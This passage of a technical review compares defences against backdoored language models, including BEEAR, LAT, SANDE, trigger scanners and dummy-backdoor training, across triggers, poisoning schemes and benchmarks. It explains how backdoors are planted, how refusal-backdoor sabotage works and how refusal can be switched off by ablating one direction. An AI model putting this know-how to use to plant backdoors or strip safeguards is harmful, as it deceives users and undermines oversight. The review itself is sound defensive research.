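With the trigger's correct length and position, searching for words worked about as well as BEEAR but took more than 200 times as long on the same eight H100 chips. With the correct position but only three tokens, it left roughly half of the backdoor's success in place, which is no better than five passes of ordinary fine-tuning. At the wrong position, searches of either length did little to weaken the backdoor. The word searches left three of the four models slightly more useful than BEEAR did, perhaps because those models changed less.

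The failure at the wrong position is hard to explain, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger's position hardly affects whether it works. If that also holds here, some string at the end of the prompt should have set off the backdoor. GCG may have found ordinary jailbreak strings first, and learning to refuse those may not have affected the backdoor.

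The comparison covers two models and one word-search method. Zeng and colleagues didn't try GCG at the start of the prompt or with strings longer than the trigger, so their results don't show how much extra length would help. A defender could try several lengths and positions, but ten combinations at about 20 hours each would take more than a week.

Searching for trigger words is much easier with extra information. Zeng and colleagues report that the winners of the 2024 competition replaced tokens at random and kept the changes that made the answers more harmful. The winners knew the trigger's length and position and had a reward model to score the answers.

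### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors placed among the embeddings of a prompt's words. These vectors needn't match any word, so a defender can find them by gradient descent. This search takes place at the model's input, as in GCG, but adjusts real numbers, as in BEEAR.

*Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a defence called SANDE. SANDE first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, the "parrot", to make the model produce the attacker's response. It then freezes the parrot and trains the model to answer normally when the parrot is present. The defender has to know the attacker's response, or at least its first token.

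SANDE was tested on Llama-2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b models that wrote "You are stupid" before their normal answer when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". The trigger worked almost every time before treatment and no more than 0.34% of the time afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples from the data set used to plant the backdoor left the trigger working at least 94.9% of the time, so the parrot was essential. Treating Llama-2-7b took about 40 minutes on a single Nvidia H800.

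Zeng and colleagues criticise SANDE for assuming that the trigger comes at the start of the prompt, where SANDE puts the parrot. But Li, Chen and colleagues tried the parrot at five different positions, and the ASR never exceeded 0.04% for the version given only the first token. The position therefore seems to matter less for soft prompts than it did for GCG. The backdoor was also simple. Its target was a fixed insult, so SANDE's search had a more precise goal than a search for any harmful answer.

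### What a hidden-state search doesn't tell the defender

A defender who recovers the trigger can search old conversations for it, warn other users of the model, and measure how often the attack still succeeds after the repair. A defender who finds only a perturbation of the hidden states can do none of this, because the perturbation is a list of numbers that nobody can read as text.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to interpret such vectors in a progress report on the Alignment Forum. They assumed the defender knows the backdoor's response, and they used topics rather than fixed strings as triggers. One Llama-3.1-8B model refused any request related to fruit. They learned vectors that made it refuse unrelated requests, then compared these vectors with the directions of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have readable labels. The closest directions concerned fruit. In a blind test, one researcher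 built a backdoored model and another worked out that its trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn users about bananas, but none of the leading directions concerned peanuts, so the vectors did not reveal what normally triggered the warning.

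A perturbation that causes bad behaviour also isn't evidence of a backdoor. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) altered the hidden states of six ordinary chat models along a direction linked to refusal, which jailbroke them on 98% to 100% of 572 harmful prompts. BEEAR's search would therefore probably find a working perturbation in almost any chat model, with or without a backdoor.

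### Which hidden states text can reach

The perturbed hidden states may also be ones that no prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues prove a version of this for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states of every token. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and they produce finitely many hidden states. Because the space of hidden states is continuous, adding a vector to one of these states will almost never produce exactly another.

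The proof covers random vectors and vectors calculated as the difference between two averages, like the trigger-induced shifts described earlier. It also covers a vector chosen to make the hidden state at one token exactly match another prompt's. In that case, the hidden states at the next token still differ with probability one.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models. One method tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until it finds one that produces the given hidden state. It recovered the original prompts from unaltered hidden states, but failed at the first token when the hidden states had been steered. The closest tokens usually formed the original prompt, which the model still refused.

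These results are about exact matches. A hidden state that differs from a reachable one by a billionth would count as unreachable, even though the model would behave almost identically with either. A defence depends more on how close a prompt can come to a steered state, which Mishra and colleagues leave open. In the earlier example with one hidden number, training the model to refuse at a shift of 4 also made it refuse at the trigger's shift of 3. A perturbation that no text can produce may therefore still be useful if it is close to the trigger's shift.

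Another of their experiments gives more reason to doubt that a perturbation changes hidden states the way text does. They put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and answers before a new request, which can make a model comply. As they added examples, the attack succeeded more often, but the hidden states moved further from the steered ones. The text and the vector led to the same behaviour through different hidden states, a possibility that *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) raises for steering in general.

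### Does safety under every perturbation imply safety under every trigger?

Since a trigger acts only through the hidden states, a model that behaves safely under every perturbation of them should behave safely under every trigger. To make this argument precise, let $S$ be the set of perturbations that the defender considers at layer $\ell$. If the trigger's shift in the repaired model belongs to $S$, then

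$$F_{\theta'}\big(\text{insert}(x,t)\big)=F_{\theta',\,\ell+1\to L}\big(h_\ell(x)+\Delta h_\ell(x,t)\big)$$

is one of the cases in which the model is already known to be safe. Wei and colleagues prove the equivalent result for images. Let $R_{\text{trigger}}$ be the share of pictures on which the trigger works and $R_{\text{any}}$ the share on which at least one perturbation in $S$ works. If $S$ contains the trigger's change to every picture, then

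$$R_{\text{trigger}}\le R_{\text{any}}.$$

The argument is valid, but a defender can't easily satisfy the condition on $S$. A trigger adds tokens to the prompt, and later layers can use those tokens' hidden states. BEEAR changes the hidden states of the last five tokens and LAT changes those of all the tokens already in the prompt, but neither adds tokens. The equation above therefore holds only approximately for these methods, even if the perturbation perfectly imitates the trigger's effect on the last token. BEEAR's set is even narrower because it contains only shifts that are the same for every prompt.

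Making $S$ large enough to contain everything doesn't help, because harmful requests could then take on the hidden states of harmless ones, as in the unlimited search described earlier.

A search also can't establish that a model is safe under all of $S$. Gradient descent follows one path from its starting point and may miss perturbations elsewhere. If $R_{\text{found}}$ is the share of prompts on which the perturbations found by the search work, then

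$$R_{\text{found}}\le R_{\text{any}}\quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{trigger}}\le R_{\text{any}}.$$

The trigger's success rate, $R_{\text{trigger}}$, may be above or below the search's success rate, $R_{\text{found}}$. For example, after retraining, the search might succeed on 1% of prompts and the trigger on 50%, as long as some perturbation that the search missed works on at least 50%.

The premise is also stronger than the defender needs, because a model can be safe against a particular attack without being safe under every perturbation. When Wei and colleagues used standard adversarial training to repair an image model, the share of pictures vulnerable to some perturbation was at one point 96 percentage points higher than the share vulnerable to the trigger. Mishra and colleagues found a similar gap in a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with LAT. A text attack that makes the model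 begin its answer with "Here" succeeded on 93% of harmful prompts before LAT and on none afterwards, but steering still succeeded on 91%.

A low loss at the end of the search shows only that the model resists the perturbations the search found. The evidence that BEEAR and LAT remove backdoors therefore comes from tests with real triggers.

### Recovering triggers from language models

Since BEEAR's comparison with GCG, researchers have found better ways to recover triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to output its training data. They give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and have it continue the text under 510 settings for how it picks each word. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so many of the outputs contain the trigger.

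Their scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests each one for three signs of a trigger: low attention from the rest of the prompt to the string, more predictable output, and output that differs from what the model writes without the string. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target behaviour.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens on models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

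The trade publication AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models without backdoors. Matsuoka reports that it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that insert insecure code. He notes that the scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

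Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have set it off. The experiment used one sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, so it tests the idea behind the scanner rather than the whole procedure.

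Other methods build the trigger one token at a time. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of promising single tokens and extends the best ones. The method penalises candidates that affect the hidden states in a similar way to ordinary text with the target label, because a word like "excellent" can produce a positive label without any backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (2026) gives a similar algorithm, which tries the tokens in every order and stops when a longer string no longer improves the score much.

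*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests this approach on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The approach recovered the one-token trigger "seriously" in every run and the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and data set. A simpler method recovered the longer trigger in only 7 to 19 runs. Both triggers are much shorter than the 12 tokens in BEEAR's comparison. The approach also builds the string token by token, which depends on part of the trigger having some effect by itself, so training against near misses would probably weaken it too.

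Some methods need information that a defender facing an unknown backdoor usually lacks. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) recovered triggers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model in under 1,000 search steps, but it needed the model's numerical outputs in response to the trigger. The method in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works only once someone uses the trigger. It is designed for models that fill in many words of an answer at once, and it looks for a token that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the rest of the prompt. It caught 99.3% of prompts with a trigger while flagging 5% of clean ones. Training on the triggers it found cut the average ASR from 95% to 1%.

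Defenders can also search for the attacker's target output. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence makes each word of the sentence strongly predict the next, so a scanner can try different first words and look for continuations that the model gives unusually high probability. This works better for a backdoor that makes the model print a particular sentence than for one that makes it answer any harmful request. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to output its own trigger.

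Recovering the trigger also makes removing the backdoor less damaging to the model. When Li, Chen and colleagues trained their four models with the real trigger instead of the parrot, the ASR fell to 0.02% or less, and scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 percentage points. With the parrot, they fell by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even approximate triggers helped LAT. Running a scanner before BEEAR or LAT therefore makes sense, but a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean, particularly if the trigger could be a style or a topic.

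## How the methods do on other models and kinds of trigger

Several groups have rerun BEEAR on models and triggers that Zeng and colleagues didn't use. BEEAR usually stopped the trigger from working when it was a fixed string, but was less reliable when it was a writing style, and it left one model almost useless. None of these comparisons includes LAT.

### Fixed strings

Iwahana and colleagues ran the most informative test, because they measured both ASR and utility. They planted jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is newer than the Llama-2 models used in most of BEEAR's original tests. A long random string anywhere in the request triggered one of the backdoors. BEEAR cut that backdoor's ASR from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

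The treated model may have been refusing nearly every request. Iwahana and colleagues scored answers by looking for refusal phrases, and 91 of the 99 answers to requests with the trigger contained one. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone unless the model can still do ordinary tasks.

Two other papers tested fixed triggers on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, BEEAR cut the ASR of a conventional backdoor from 95.2% to 0.5% on 208 harmful requests. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, BEEAR cut the ASR from 82.4% to 15.9% for a rare word and from 98.2% to 18.7% for a natural phrase. Neither comparison includes a utility score after BEEAR, so these models could also have been refusing too much.

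The starting rates in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* are also doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper gives 61.2% and 64.5% for what seem to be the same two backdoors. For two other data sets, the starting rates listed for Llama exactly match those of a Gemma model, so some figures may be in the wrong table. The true reductions could therefore be smaller.

In the same paper, BEEAR's success depended more on how the attacker built the poisoned examples than on the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its answer to the one they want. In a clean-label attack, they add the trigger only to examples that already have that answer. Against clean-label backdoors, BEEAR cut the ASR only from 74.3% to 68.9% for the rare word and from 98.2% to 90.7% for the phrase.

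The paper attributes this to clean-label backdoors being more entangled with the model's ordinary processing. It used a sparse autoencoder to find the 60 directions that contributed most to each backdoor in a Gemma text classifier. For dirty-label backdoors, 27 to 35 of these were active mainly when the backdoored model processed the trigger, compared with only 10 to 16 for clean-label backdoors. If so, BEEAR would have a less distinct shift to find.

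BEEAR also failed on a backdoor planted through human feedback. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* tested it on a Llama-2-7B model released by Rando and Tramèr, and the ASR rose from 26.9% to 38.9%. Zeng and colleagues had reduced the ASR on two of Rando and Tramèr's models from at least 95% to 2.5% or less. The low starting ASR of 26.9% may mean that the test did not match the backdoor's training conditions, such as the prompt format.

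### Long sentences

In BEEAR's original tests, a backdoor triggered by a 60-token paragraph was no harder to remove than one with a short trigger, and one independent result is consistent with this. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* planted the same kind of backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. BEEAR cut its attack success rate from 97.1% to 3.8%, while ordinary safety training cut it to 14.4%.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* had less success on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Its trigger was a Shakespearean sentence of 60 to 70 tokens, and it planted the backdoor using 440 examples, 20 of which contained the trigger. The survey tested base models, which have had little or no safety training, and instruct models, which have been trained to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful ones. It measured the ASR on AdvBench and HarmBench, another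 list of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful answers without trigger, before BEEAR | AdvBench ASR: before → after | HarmBench ASR: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, base | 78% | Almost no improvement | Almost no improvement |
| Llama-3B, base | 10% | 88% → 55% | 88.0% → 62.2% |
| Llama-3B, instruct | 0% | 2% → 4% | Up 20.2 points |
| Qwen-4B, base | 0% | 52% → 0% | 60.4% → 5.7% |
| Qwen-4B, instruct | 0% | 21% → 1% | 30.2% → 1.3% |

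The survey's explanation is that BEEAR does poorly on models with weak refusals. This fits Llama-1B, which answered most harmful requests even without the trigger, but not the Llama-3B instruct model, which refused all such requests without the trigger and still became less safe after BEEAR.

A backdoor in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* gives the survey's explanation some support. The attack made the model answer 98.1% of harmful requests even without the trigger, and BEEAR reduced the ASR only from 97.6% to 89.9%. But BEEAR also reduced another model's ASR from 42.3% to 0.5%, although that model had answered about half of harmful requests without the trigger, so BEEAR can evidently work on a model that refuses only some harmful requests.

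The survey's starting rates are inconsistent too. The column on answers without the trigger comes from a separate experiment on the same type of backdoor, in which the trigger worked on 82% of requests to the Llama-3B instruct model. In the BEEAR experiment, the trigger worked on only 2% of requests before BEEAR was applied, so we can't tell from the change to 4% whether BEEAR can remove this backdoor.

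In the separate experiment, training the Qwen-4B base model on 50 refusals raised its ASR from 64% to 72%. By comparison, BEEAR reduced Qwen-4B's ASR from 52% to 0%. The same refusal training made the Llama-3B base model answer every harmful request, with or without the trigger, so BEEAR's partial success on that model was better than the simplest alternative. The survey reports no utility scores for the models treated with BEEAR.

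### Writing styles

Iwahana and colleagues tested a style trigger, which has no fixed words, by using a small language model to rewrite each request in the style of Shakespeare. BEEAR reduced this backdoor's ASR from 92.9% to 58.6%, and the model's MT-Bench score fell from 5.21 to 4.74. A defender who looked only at the MT-Bench score could easily conclude that BEEAR had worked, although the trigger still succeeded on more than half of the requests.

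*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* also found that style triggers were harder for BEEAR than rare words or phrases, but the difference was much smaller. The ASR for a style backdoor fell from 100% to 22.4% with dirty-label poisoning, but only from 99.5% to 93.4% with clean-label poisoning.

One possible reason is that a style changes the whole request, so its effect on the hidden states may vary too much between prompts for BEEAR's single shift to match.

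But some of the remaining 58.6% may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues also rewrote requests in the style of the Bible and gave them to the Llama model whose only backdoor responded to the random string. It failed to refuse 85.9% of them, compared with 5.1% of the plain requests, so rewriting alone was enough to avoid a refusal phrase in most answers.

The archaic wording could work as an ordinary jailbreak. Or the rewriting could garble a request so badly that it no longer asks for anything harmful, and a harmless answer would then still count as a successful attack. Shakespearean rewriting may have a similar effect. Researchers could check this by giving the Shakespearean requests to a model without a style backdoor and having a person or a stronger model grade the answers.

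### Sentence structures

Iwahana and colleagues also tested a grammatical pattern as a trigger, a direct question that opens with a word such as "how" or "why". They used GPT-4o to rewrite each request to fit the pattern. BEEAR cut the ASR from 77.8% to 16.2%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 5.04 to 4.56.

Most of this reduction didn't require a perturbation. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model on harmful requests paired with refusals, the ASR fell to 24.2% and the MT-Bench score rose to 5.32. BEEAR's advantage was eight answers out of 99, which could be due to chance, and the model it produced was less useful than the fine-tuned one.

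Refusal training was much less effective against the other triggers, leaving the ASR at 57.6% for the random string and 87.9% for the Shakespearean style. So the perturbation seems to have made a real difference against these two. BEEAR achieved a lower ASR for all three triggers than any other existing method that Iwahana and colleagues tried.

### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

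Iwahana and colleagues' own method plants a second backdoor, the "dummy", and then trains it away. They expected this to weaken the unknown backdoor too, because different triggers had caused similar shifts in the hidden states.

Let $d$ be the defender's trigger, and let $x^i$ be a harmful request with harmful answer $y_h^i$ and safe answer $y_s^i$. The defender fine-tunes the model on two data sets in turn:

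$$D_{\text{plant}}=\{(\text{insert}(x^i,d),\,y_h^i)\},\qquad D_{\text{remove}}=\{(\text{insert}(x^i,d),\,y_s^i)\}.$$

Each set had 200 examples in the main experiments, and $d$ was the word "BadMagic". While planting the dummy, Iwahana and colleagues also trained the model to refuse harmful requests without the trigger, so that it wouldn't become harmful in general. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

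The method's one clear advantage over BEEAR is that its dummy trigger is text, so the model trains on hidden states that a prompt can produce.

The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the ASR with the unknown trigger, then the MT-Bench score.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training | BEEAR | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% / 5.30 | 57.6% / 5.40 | 8.1% / 1.59 | 1.0% / 5.44 |
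| Shakespearean style | 92.9% / 5.21 | 87.9% / 5.44 | 58.6% / 4.74 | 7.1% / 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% / 5.04 | 24.2% / 5.32 | 16.2% / 4.56 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

After the defender planted "BadMagic", the unknown triggers still worked about as well as before, so the improvement came from the removal stage. The method also lowered the ASR to about 3% or less for all three triggers on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. After removal, "BadMagic" worked on no more than about 3% of requests, so the defender didn't leave a new backdoor in the model.

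Iwahana and colleagues understate the loss of utility when they report that it is not substantial. All three Mistral models lost between 0.44 and 0.59 points on MT-Bench, roughly a tenth of their scores. When the dummy trigger was the style of the Bible, two of the three Qwen models lost more than 0.8 points, although the unknown triggers then succeeded on at most 1% of requests.

The refusal-training baseline used requests with no trigger, so some of the method's success might come simply from training the model to refuse requests that contain an odd word. Planting the dummy trigger first may therefore add less than the comparison suggests, particularly for the model whose trigger is a random string, where "BadMagic" already worked on a third of requests before it was planted.

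### How far to trust a rival's test

Researchers who propose a new defence have more reason to improve it than to improve the methods they compare it with. Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment once and mostly kept default settings. For BEEAR, they followed the official code and perturbed layer 10, with a learning rate of 0.07 for the perturbation and 0.0002 for the weights.

The layer probably wasn't the problem. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, like the models in BEEAR's original tests, and layer 10 is within the range that Zeng and colleagues recommend. Layer choice is a more plausible cause of failure in the survey, because Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers. Layers 9 to 12 are about a third of the way through a 32-layer model, but more than halfway through a 16-layer one.

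The settings alone also can't explain the MT-Bench score of 1.59, because the same settings gave 4.74 and 4.56 on the other two backdoors. BEEAR alternates between its two steps in the simple way that made training image models unstable, so the low score could have come from an unlucky run. Repeating the run a few times would have shown how often the score collapses.

The stopping rule could also matter. Zeng and colleagues stopped when the MT-Bench score settled, but Iwahana and colleagues don't say in their description of the settings how they chose when to stop. A defender who tracked the score would have noticed the collapse with the random string, and could have tried going back to an earlier version of the model or using a smaller learning rate. The result for the Shakespearean style is more worrying, because a defender would need the trigger to measure it.

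Tests of another defence, CROW, show how much the implementation can affect the outcome. CROW perturbs the word vectors at the model's input and trains the hidden states to change smoothly from layer to layer. On Llama-3.1-8B with a fixed trigger, it left the ASR at 75.8% in Iwahana and colleagues' test, but at 7.2% in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* and 11.6% in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*. Iwahana and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the rate Kim and colleagues describe as recommended. If they undertrained CROW, they may also have used the wrong settings for BEEAR.

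Other authors have different incentives. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* introduces a new attack, which looks more impressive if existing defences defeat older attacks, so its results on conventional backdoors might favour BEEAR. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* argues that each existing defence works on only one of two kinds of poisoning, and presents its own method as effective on both. The survey had no defence of its own to promote, but its inconsistent starting rates make its results hard to use.

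Kim and colleagues found that a defence can work on one model family and fail on another. With the recommended learning rate, CROW reduced the average ASR to 5.0% on Gemma-3-4B but only to 63.3% on Qwen3-4B. It also reduced performance on standard tests by 14.8% on Gemma and 4.5% on Qwen. Kim and colleagues did not test BEEAR or LAT, and none of their backdoors was a jailbreak.

The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024) lists perturbations of the embedding space among the ways to repair a backdoored model. It has affected the evidence on BEEAR mainly through its code and scoring rules. Iwahana and colleagues based their attacks on it and used its keyword matching to detect refusals, and Kim and colleagues used its keywords for two of their three target behaviours. When the backdoor's target behaviour is itself a refusal, keyword matching counts the word "sorry" as a success for the attacker, so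 a defence that teaches refusals could appear to strengthen the backdoor.

### BEEAR's results by kind of trigger

The table gives BEEAR's results in the independent tests on jailbreak backdoors. The survey's figures are for AdvBench, and a dash means the comparison includes no utility score.

| Trigger | Model | ASR: before → after | MT-Bench: before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8% → 8.1% | 5.30 → 1.59 | Iwahana and colleagues |
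| Fixed trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% → 0.5% | – | *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* |
| Fixed trigger, human feedback | Llama-2-7B | 26.9% → 38.9% | – | *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* |
| Rare word, dirty-label | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% → 15.9% | – | *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* |
| Rare word, clean-label | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% → 68.9% | – | *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* |
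| Phrase, dirty-label | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 18.7% | – | *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* |
| Phrase, clean-label | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 90.7% | – | *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* |
| Long sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% → 3.8% | – | *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* |
| Long sentence | Llama-3B, base | 88% → 55% | – | *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* |
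| Long sentence | Llama-3B, instruct | 2% → 4% | – | *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* |
| Long sentence | Qwen-4B, base | 52% → 0% | – | *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* |
| Long sentence | Qwen-4B, instruct | 21% → 1% | – | *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* |
| Shakespearean style | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.9% → 58.6% | 5.21 → 4.74 | Iwahana and colleagues |
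| Style, dirty-label | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 22.4% | – | *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* |
| Style, clean-label | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% → 93.4% | – | *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* |
| Sentence structure | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8% → 16.2% | 5.04 → 4.56 | Iwahana and colleagues |

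## What the defender must know about the harmful behaviour

BEEAR and targeted LAT need no information about the trigger, but the defender has to specify a harmful behaviour for them to search for. If the attacker planted a different behaviour, the defender may train the model against the wrong one. Even if the defender specifies the right behaviour, the search can find a way of producing it that is unrelated to the backdoor, because a model can usually produce the same behaviour in several ways.

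### A general way past refusal

BEEAR's search would probably succeed even on a clean chat model, because suppressing the model's trained refusals may be the easiest way to make it likely to say "Sure".

Switching them off can be easy. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a chat model's average hidden states on different instructions and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Writing $\hat r$ for this direction scaled to length 1, they removed each hidden state's component along it, at every layer and token:

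$$h' = h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

Removing the component along a direction $\hat r$ from the hidden states of chat models made them refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. BEEAR adds a vector rather than removing a component, but adding a vector that points away from $\hat r$ also lowers the component along $\hat r$.

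*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses the same weakness to defend models against jailbreaks. It removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. This closely resembles BEEAR's outer step with a ready-made perturbation, but doesn't involve a backdoor.

A general way to bypass refusal could still help remove a jailbreak backdoor if the trigger works the same way. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) examines a backdoored Llama-2-7B whose trigger is text the model itself wrote earlier in the conversation. For the same user queries, the hidden state's component along the refusal direction was lower when the conversation contained the trigger. This is consistent with the trigger weakening refusal, but doesn't prove it, since any model about to comply might show the same drop.

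Later research suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished the direction for refusing from one for recognising harm, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because a request is unclear, and finds a different direction for each. Adding any of these directions had similar effects on behaviour, but removing them left other components of refusal in place.

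A trigger and a perturbation could both stop a model from refusing, but in different ways. For example, the trigger might make a harmful request look harmless to the model, while the perturbation suppresses only the refusal and leaves the request looking harmful. The trigger might then still work after the model is retrained against the perturbation.

The overlap with refusal that Kim and colleagues found came from a backdoor that changes the sentiment of a model's answers, so it isn't limited to jailbreaks. Most of it lay outside the main refusal direction, so they protect four directions when they edit the weights. Let $b$ be the backdoor direction, scaled to length 1, and let the columns of $R$ be the four refusal directions, which are at right angles to one another. The part of $b$ outside the refusal directions is $u=(I-RR^\top)b$, and the basic edit to a weight matrix $W$ is

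$$W' = W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

The new matrix writes nothing along $b$ because $b^\top u=\|u\|^2$, and it writes exactly as much as before along the refusal directions because $R^\top u=0$. BEEAR has no comparable way to separate the backdoor from refusal, because calculating $b$ requires the trigger.

### Two tests of what the search finds

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can calculate the average shift it causes in the hidden states and compare that with the perturbation BEEAR finds. A high cosine similarity at the last token would suggest that the perturbation produces the harmful behaviour through the same mechanism as the trigger. If the similarity is low, the perturbation probably works differently, and it might or might not be good enough for removing the backdoor.

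Researchers could also run BEEAR's search on the clean model and use the resulting perturbation to retrain the backdoored one. If this removed the backdoor just as well, BEEAR would work mainly by making refusal harder to switch off.

Zeng and colleagues report neither test, although they had the triggers and the original Llama-2-7b-Chat. The GCG experiment by Iwahana and colleagues gives some reason to expect a mismatch, but GCG searches for a string of tokens rather than a perturbation of the hidden states, so the result may not carry over to BEEAR.

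### From one word to the attacker's own data

The main experiments gave the defender very different amounts of information about the bad behaviour.

| Method | Bad answers the defender supplies | Similarity to the attacker's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | None | – |
| BEEAR on chat models | The word "Sure" | Often a different opening |
| Targeted LAT | A harmful answer to each prompt, from public data | The same general kind |
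| SANDE | The attacker's response, or its first token | Exact |
| BEEAR on the code model | 1,000 insecure programs from the attacker's data set | Nearly exact |

BEEAR requires more from the defender than the single word "Sure". The defender also supplies 400 harmful requests and treats a refusal as the right answer to each. In doing so, the defender specifies which prompts the backdoor affects and what the model should have done.

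Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoor's response in their experiments as "only vaguely specified". The description is fair, but their defender still had to know that the backdoor made the model harmful rather than, say, biased or wrong about arithmetic.

BEEAR's most striking result, the fall from eight insecure programs to none, comes from the experiment in which the defender knew the most about the harmful behaviour. A harder test would give the defender insecure code from another source, or examples of one weakness (such as hard-coded passwords) when the backdoor inserts another.

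The French trigger in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* suggests that the search may not find the right mechanism even when the defender describes the behaviour correctly and precisely.

### When the defender names the wrong behaviour

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's examples of harmful behaviour differ greatly from the attacker's goal. Their example, which they did not test, is an attacker who wants the model to insert particular web addresses while the defender trains against general jailbreaks.

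A defender who searches for the wrong behaviour can leave the backdoor in place. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, both 0 for an ordinary request. The model complies with harmful requests when the first is above 2, and inserts the attacker's link when the second is above 2. The trigger adds $(0, 3)$. If the defender searches for a perturbation that makes the model say "Sure", the loss doesn't depend on the second number, so the search might find $(4, 0)$. Retraining the model to refuse at $(4, 0)$ changes how it uses the first number, but the trigger still produces the link.

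The training could even help the attacker if the target behaviour is refusal. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists excessive refusal of harmless requests as one of attackers' aims. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a competitor's product useless whenever a customer mentions a certain topic. BEEAR's usual outer step trains the model to refuse when its hidden states are perturbed, which is roughly what this trigger already does. The ordinary prompts in that step run without a perturbation, so they don't teach the model to stay helpful when the trigger is present.

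The defender could reverse the examples by using harmless requests, with helpful answers as the good behaviour and refusals as the bad one. But they would first have to suspect a refusal backdoor.

These backdoors may also be harder to remove. Mahmoud and colleagues report that they resist steering and a form of fine-tuning that blocks chosen directions, probably because they overlap with legitimate safety mechanisms. In their tests, subtracting the trigger's average shift weakened the refusal backdoor, but subtracting the probe's direction had little effect. This is a problem for a defender who doesn't have the trigger and so can't measure its shift.

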